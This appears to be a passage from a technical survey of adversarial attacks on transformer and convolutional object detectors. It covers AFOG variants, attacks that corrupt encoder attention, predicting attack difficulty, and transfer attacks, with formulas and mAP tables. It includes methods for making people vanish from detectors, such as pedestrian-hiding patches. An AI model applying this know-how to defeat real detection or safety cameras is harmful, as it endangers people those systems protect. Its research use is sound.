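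In its general form, AFOG raises the loss

$$L=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[f(x,b_i)-f(x',b'_i)\right]+\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[f(x,c_i)-f(x',c'_i)\right]$$

where f is the detector's confidence in the box b or class c of each of the N objects it found in the clean image. This can cause any type of error. Two variants aim at one type each:

- **AFOG-V** (vanishing) uses an empty list of objects as the desired answer and raises −L_bbox(x′, ∅) − L_cls(x′, ∅), the negative of the box and class losses against that list.
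- **AFOG-F** (fabrication) takes all the detector's predictions on the clean image, including those with very low scores, sets their scores to 1, and pulls the output towards them.

### Results on twelve detectors

Yahn and colleagues attacked twelve detectors on 5,000 COCO images. Eleven of the detectors belong to the DETR family or use DINO with various backbones. The other, DETA, is a DETR-style model that brings back NMS. The researchers call all twelve transformers, although some of the backbones, such as ConvNeXt, are convolutional. The table gives mAP for six of the twelve.

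| Detector | Clean | AFOG | AFOG-V | AFOG-F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 42.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 9.8 |
| Deformable DETR | 44.5 | 4.8 | 1.5 | 7.1 |
| AlignDETR | 51.4 | 18.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| DINO, ViTDet | 54.9 | 3.8 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| DINO, EVA | 62.1 | 12.2 | 4.1 | 8.7 |
| DETA | 62.9 | 25.6 | 3.7 | 4.3 |

The vanishing variant lowered mAP further than the general attack on eleven of the twelve models. EVA has over a billion parameters, 26 times as many as the smallest DETR, yet its mAP still fell to 4.1 under attack. Size mainly made the attack slower, at 54 seconds per image instead of 1.5.

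In the example images, the false boxes from AFOG-F spread across the whole picture on DETR but clustered in areas without objects on a DINO model. Wang and colleagues also found most false boxes in the background in attacks on detection speed.

Yahn and colleagues compare AFOG with eleven earlier attacks and report an 82.7% improvement over the next strongest, GHFD, on a Swin-based detector. AFOG reduced the detector's mAP to 7.3, compared with 42.3 for GHFD. But AFOG used the gradients of the detector under attack, whereas GHFD's perturbations came from another model, so the improvement reflects the attacker's access as much as the method. The same is true of AFOG's advantage over UEA and DAG, which left the mAP at 50.7.

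The comparison's entry for *Attack Anything* on Swin is misleading. Yahn and colleagues write that the attack has almost no effect, and list an mAP of 56.7 next to their own detector's clean score of 56.8. The 56.7 appears to be the score that Lian and colleagues measured at an IoU of 0.5 on a different Swin-based detector, whose clean score was 68.1. The background attack therefore lowered that detector's score by 11 points, whereas the comparison implies a drop of 0.1.

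AFOG can be compared more closely with TOG on convolutional detectors, because both are white-box attacks with the same limit per pixel. On PASCAL VOC, AFOG reduced mAP to 0.50 on SSD300 and 2.38 on Faster R-CNN, while TOG reduced it to 0.86 and 2.64. TOG was stronger on YOLOv3, where it reduced mAP to 0.56, compared with 2.28 for AFOG. TOG therefore does about as well as AFOG on these models without using any map.

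### What the map contributes

Yahn and colleagues also ran AFOG with the map fixed at 1. Measured by the mAP left after the attack, learning the map improved the attack by 15.1% on average and by 30.6% on DINO with an InternImage backbone, the largest gain. If these percentages are relative to the fixed-map version, InternImage's mAP fell from 56.9 to about 10.5 with the map fixed and to 7.3 with the map learned. Learning the map would then account for about 3 of the 50 points lost.

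Some of that small gain may come from larger steps rather than better-chosen pixels. A weight of 1.5 makes each step at a pixel 50% larger, so the perturbation there reaches its limit sooner, which matters when the attack has only ten steps. Comparing AFOG with a version that takes larger steps everywhere, or one that shuffles the learned weights between pixels, would show how much the choice of pixels contributes.

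The map also does not confine the perturbation. On DETR, AFOG changed 97% of the pixels, by an average of 4.4 brightness levels, so in the survey's terms it is an unrestricted attack. Yahn and colleagues describe it as less perceptible than earlier attacks, and on the convolutional detectors its L2 distortion was lower than TOG's. By structural similarity, however, AFOG distorted images more, scoring about 0.79 to 0.80 compared with 0.86 to 0.88 for TOG.

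### Where the map settles

In early steps, the map tends to concentrate on the main objects, then it spreads to their surroundings. In one picture of a boat, it eventually gave weight to part of the sky. Yahn and colleagues take this as evidence that the pixels useful to the attack need not be the ones people would expect.

Square Attack's perturbations moved in the opposite direction, from the whole image towards the objects. The difference may come from the pixel limit. Once AFOG has changed the pixels on an object as much as the limit allows, only changes elsewhere can increase the loss further. If so, the early maps are the better guide to where the detector is most sensitive, because the late maps show where the image could still be changed.

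AFOG's failures suggest that objects still matter. The attack failed most often on the central subject of a picture, such as a person. In one failed example, the map concentrated on a distant person and the attack created many false boxes there. In another, the map missed a fire hydrant completely. In a successful example, the map clearly covered the main objects. Yahn and colleagues conclude that the failed maps had learned the wrong pixels, which is in some tension with their argument against assuming that the foreground is important.

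All of this evidence is selected pictures. Yahn and colleagues do not report what share of the map's weight falls on objects, on their edges or on the background. This would be easy to measure with COCO's object outlines for all 5,000 images, at every step of the attack.

The AFOG paper examines DETR's own attention during the attack. At the start, a point on an elephant attended strongly to the rest of the elephant. By the eighth step this attention had disappeared, but it remained in the examples where the attack failed. AFOG does not target attention, so its disappearance was a side effect of the detection loss.

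### Corrupting the encoder's attention directly

*Corrupting Attention*, from August 2026, makes that side effect the goal. The attacker runs the detector on the clean image, keeps the boxes that score above 0.5, and selects every encoder cell whose centre lies inside one of them. For those cells, the attacker chooses a corrupted set of attention scores Z* and minimises

$$L=\frac{1}{n_h\,|O|}\sum_{m=1}^{n_h}\sum_{t\in O}\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\left(Z^{(m)}_{ts}(x+\delta)-Z^{*(m)}_{ts}\right)^2$$

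where O is the set of selected cells, S is the total number of cells and n_h is the number of attention heads, which compute separate sets of weights in parallel. The perturbation may change any pixel by up to 8 levels, and the loss does not contain the detector's output at all.

The output boxes thus serve to locate the target, as in PRFA, but they select which internal computations to disrupt and not which pixels to change. The attack uses four kinds of corrupted scores. With the car cell's original scores of 4, 1 and 0, they work as follows:

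| Target | New scores | Weights on car, road and sky |
|---|---|---|
| Dispersion: all scores equal | 0, 0, 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| Re-ranking: order reversed | 0, 3, 4 | 0.01, 0.27, 0.72 |
| Permutation: scores shuffled | e.g. 1, 0, 4 | 0.05, 0.02, 0.94 |
| Peak suppression: peak moved to the least attended cell | 0, 0, 4 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.96 |

All four reduced DETR's mAP from 42.1 to below 3. Dispersion was the strongest, reducing it to 0.97, while random noise of the same size reduced it only to 39.9. Attacking the last encoder layer alone worked as well as attacking all six. Dispersion was weaker when the attacker used the weights A instead of the scores Z, leaving an mAP of 7.96, which is consistent with the weak gradients that Lovisotto and colleagues described.

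*Corrupting Attention* compares its results with the general form of AFOG under the same budget and number of steps. The next table adds AFOG's vanishing variant, which the paper leaves out of its comparison. The last column uses dispersion throughout.

| Detector | AFOG | AFOG-V | Encoder attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 0.97 |
| DETR, ResNet-101 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 0.93 |
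| DINO, ResNet-50 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 4.18 |
| DINO, ConvNeXt | 3.9 | 1.9 | 3.98 |
| DINO, Swin-L | 7.3 | 2.4 | 4.73 |
| DINO, InternImage | 7.3 | 2.8 | 5.75 |
| DINO, FocalNet | 7.3 | 2.5 | 4.12 |
| DINO, EVA | 12.2 | 4.1 | 11.56 |

The encoder attack beats general AFOG on seven of the eight detectors, all except ConvNeXt. It beats AFOG-V only on the two DETR models, where attention covers the whole image, while AFOG-V leaves a lower mAP on all six DINO models. On DINO with Swin-L, re-ranking did better than dispersion and lowered mAP to 1.44, below AFOG-V's 2.4, but *Corrupting Attention* reports re-ranking results for only one DINO model.

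The perturbations also transferred between DETR and DINO. Those computed on DETR lowered DINO's mAP from 49.2 to 12.2, while AFOG's lowered it to 17.8. Those computed on DINO lowered DETR's mAP from 42.1 to 12.4, while AFOG's lowered it to 13.2. Both detectors had ResNet-50 backbones, so the test does not show whether corrupted attention carries over to a model with a different backbone.

### Predicting how hard a person is to hide

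AFOG's trouble with central figures raises the question of whether an attacker can tell beforehand which images will be difficult. Xu, Wang and Lu (2026), in *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?*, tested this on YOLOv8s, a convolutional detector. (They are not the group behind the 2022 background attack.) For each detected person, they compute the margin g = log s − log τ, where s is the detection's score and τ the threshold. They then estimate how far the image has to move in the steepest direction before the margin reaches zero:

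$$r=\frac{2g}{b+\sqrt{b^2-2\kappa g}}$$

Here b is the size of the gradient and κ is the curvature along the gradient's direction. A person with a score of 0.75 at a threshold of 0.25 has a margin of 1.10. If b is 2 and the curvature is zero, the distance is 0.55. With a curvature of 1, the slope flattens and the distance grows to 0.66. We can compute this estimate from one gradient and one further derivative, without running an attack.

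Xu and colleagues compared this estimate with the number of steps that two attacks needed, up to a limit of 500. For PGD, the rank correlation was 0.98 on the driving scenes of BDD100K and 0.92 on EventPed, a harder pedestrian dataset. For TOG, it was 0.61 and 0.70. (A later table gives 0.73 for TOG on EventPed.)

The PGD result is not very surprising, because PGD follows much the same slope in small steps of fixed length, so the number of steps should closely match the estimated distance. TOG is the more informative test because it uses a different loss, and for TOG the prediction is useful but far from exact. Largely the same images were hardest for both attacks. On BDD100K, 71% of the hardest fifth for one attack were also in the hardest fifth for the other.

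An attacker can use the estimate to run more steps on difficult images. On BDD100K, this let PGD use about 11 fewer steps per image and TOG about 2 fewer, at the same success rate.

An attack counted as successful as soon as one person vanished, so each image's score reflects only the person who was easiest to hide. A faint pedestrian in the distance can make an image count as easy even if the person in the centre is hard to hide. The method could also estimate the difficulty of each region, since the attacker could compute the gradient over only the object's pixels or only the background, but Xu and colleagues did not try this.

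### Newer detectors and transferred attacks

AFOG and the encoder attack reduced the accuracy of modern transformers to almost nothing, yet Nguyen and colleagues found newer detectors more robust than older ones. They used EBAD to compute perturbations on groups of other models and tested them on COCO. They mention 26 detectors, but their table lists 23. The percentages below are falls in mAP caused by perturbations computed jointly on Faster R-CNN, YOLOv3, SSD and FCOS, none of which is among the detectors shown.

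| Detector | Random noise | All objects | Small (under 32² pixels) | Large (over 96² pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 5.3% | 23.3% | 33.0% | 20.9% |
| RetinaNet, ResNet-101 | 5.2% | 23.1% | 35.0% | 21.6% |
| YOLOv3, MobileNetV2 | 2.4% | 9.5% | 15.1% | 8.3% |
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 5.5% | 25.5% | 33.2% | 26.9% |
| RTMDet-L | 3.8% | 9.9% | 23.3% | 8.3% |
| GLIP, Swin-L | 1.9% | 6.3% | 16.1% | 4.3% |
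| Grounding DINO, Swin-B | 2.5% | 6.1% | 14.2% | 3.5% |

RTMDet, GLIP and Grounding DINO, the newest models in the test, lost much less than most of the older ones. (GLIP and Grounding DINO also learn from text that describes images.) Age does not explain the whole pattern, because DETR lost as much as the older ResNet detectors, and YOLOv3 with a MobileNet backbone lost as little as RTMDet. Similarity to the source models may matter more than age, since two of the four, Faster R-CNN and FCOS, had ResNet-50 backbones.

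Every detector in the table lost more of its score on small objects than on large ones, as detectors did under the background patches of 2018. Percentages exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because detectors start from a lower score on small objects. For example, a fall from 20 to 14 is a 30% loss, while a fall from 60 to 48 is a 20% loss but twice as many points.

A small loss under a transferred attack does not show that a detector would resist an attack made for it. For small changes, a sign-gradient attack with limit ε raises the target's loss by about

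$$\epsilon\sum_i |g_i| \quad\text{(computed on the target)} \qquad\qquad \epsilon\sum_i g_i\,\mathrm{sign}(h_i) \quad\text{(computed on another model)}$$

where g_i and h_i are the gradients of the target and the other model at pixel value i. If all the entries of g are equally large and the signs agree at 55% of them, the transferred attack achieves 55% − 45% = 10% of the effect. The target may be just as sensitive as any other detector. The attack simply pushes almost half of the pixel values the wrong way.

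For example, when Winter and colleagues transferred OSFD from YOLOv3 to DINO with a large Swin backbone, DINO's mAP fell by 27%. AFOG-V, computed on a detector of the same type, reduced that detector's mAP by 96%. Attackers often have the access AFOG-V requires, since Nguyen and colleagues took the weights of all their detectors from a public software library.

The choice of source model can also change the result. In *AdvSerial* (2026), a study of patches that hide pedestrians from cameras mounted on infrastructure, patches computed on YOLO models succeeded against Deformable DETR in 16% to 62% of cases, depending on the YOLO version. Patches computed on Deformable DETR succeeded against YOLO models in about 74% of cases. A test using only the weakest source would have made Deformable DETR look fairly safe.

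A weak attack can make a detector look robust even in a white-box test. When Nguyen and colleagues computed EBAD on DETR itself, it lowered DETR's mAP by only 8%, and they list DETR among the relatively robust models. AFOG lowered the mAP of a DETR with the same backbone by 90%, using a smaller limit per pixel and the same number of steps. DETA looked fairly robust to the general form of AFOG, which left it with an mAP of 25.6, but the vanishing variant reduced its mAP to 3.7.
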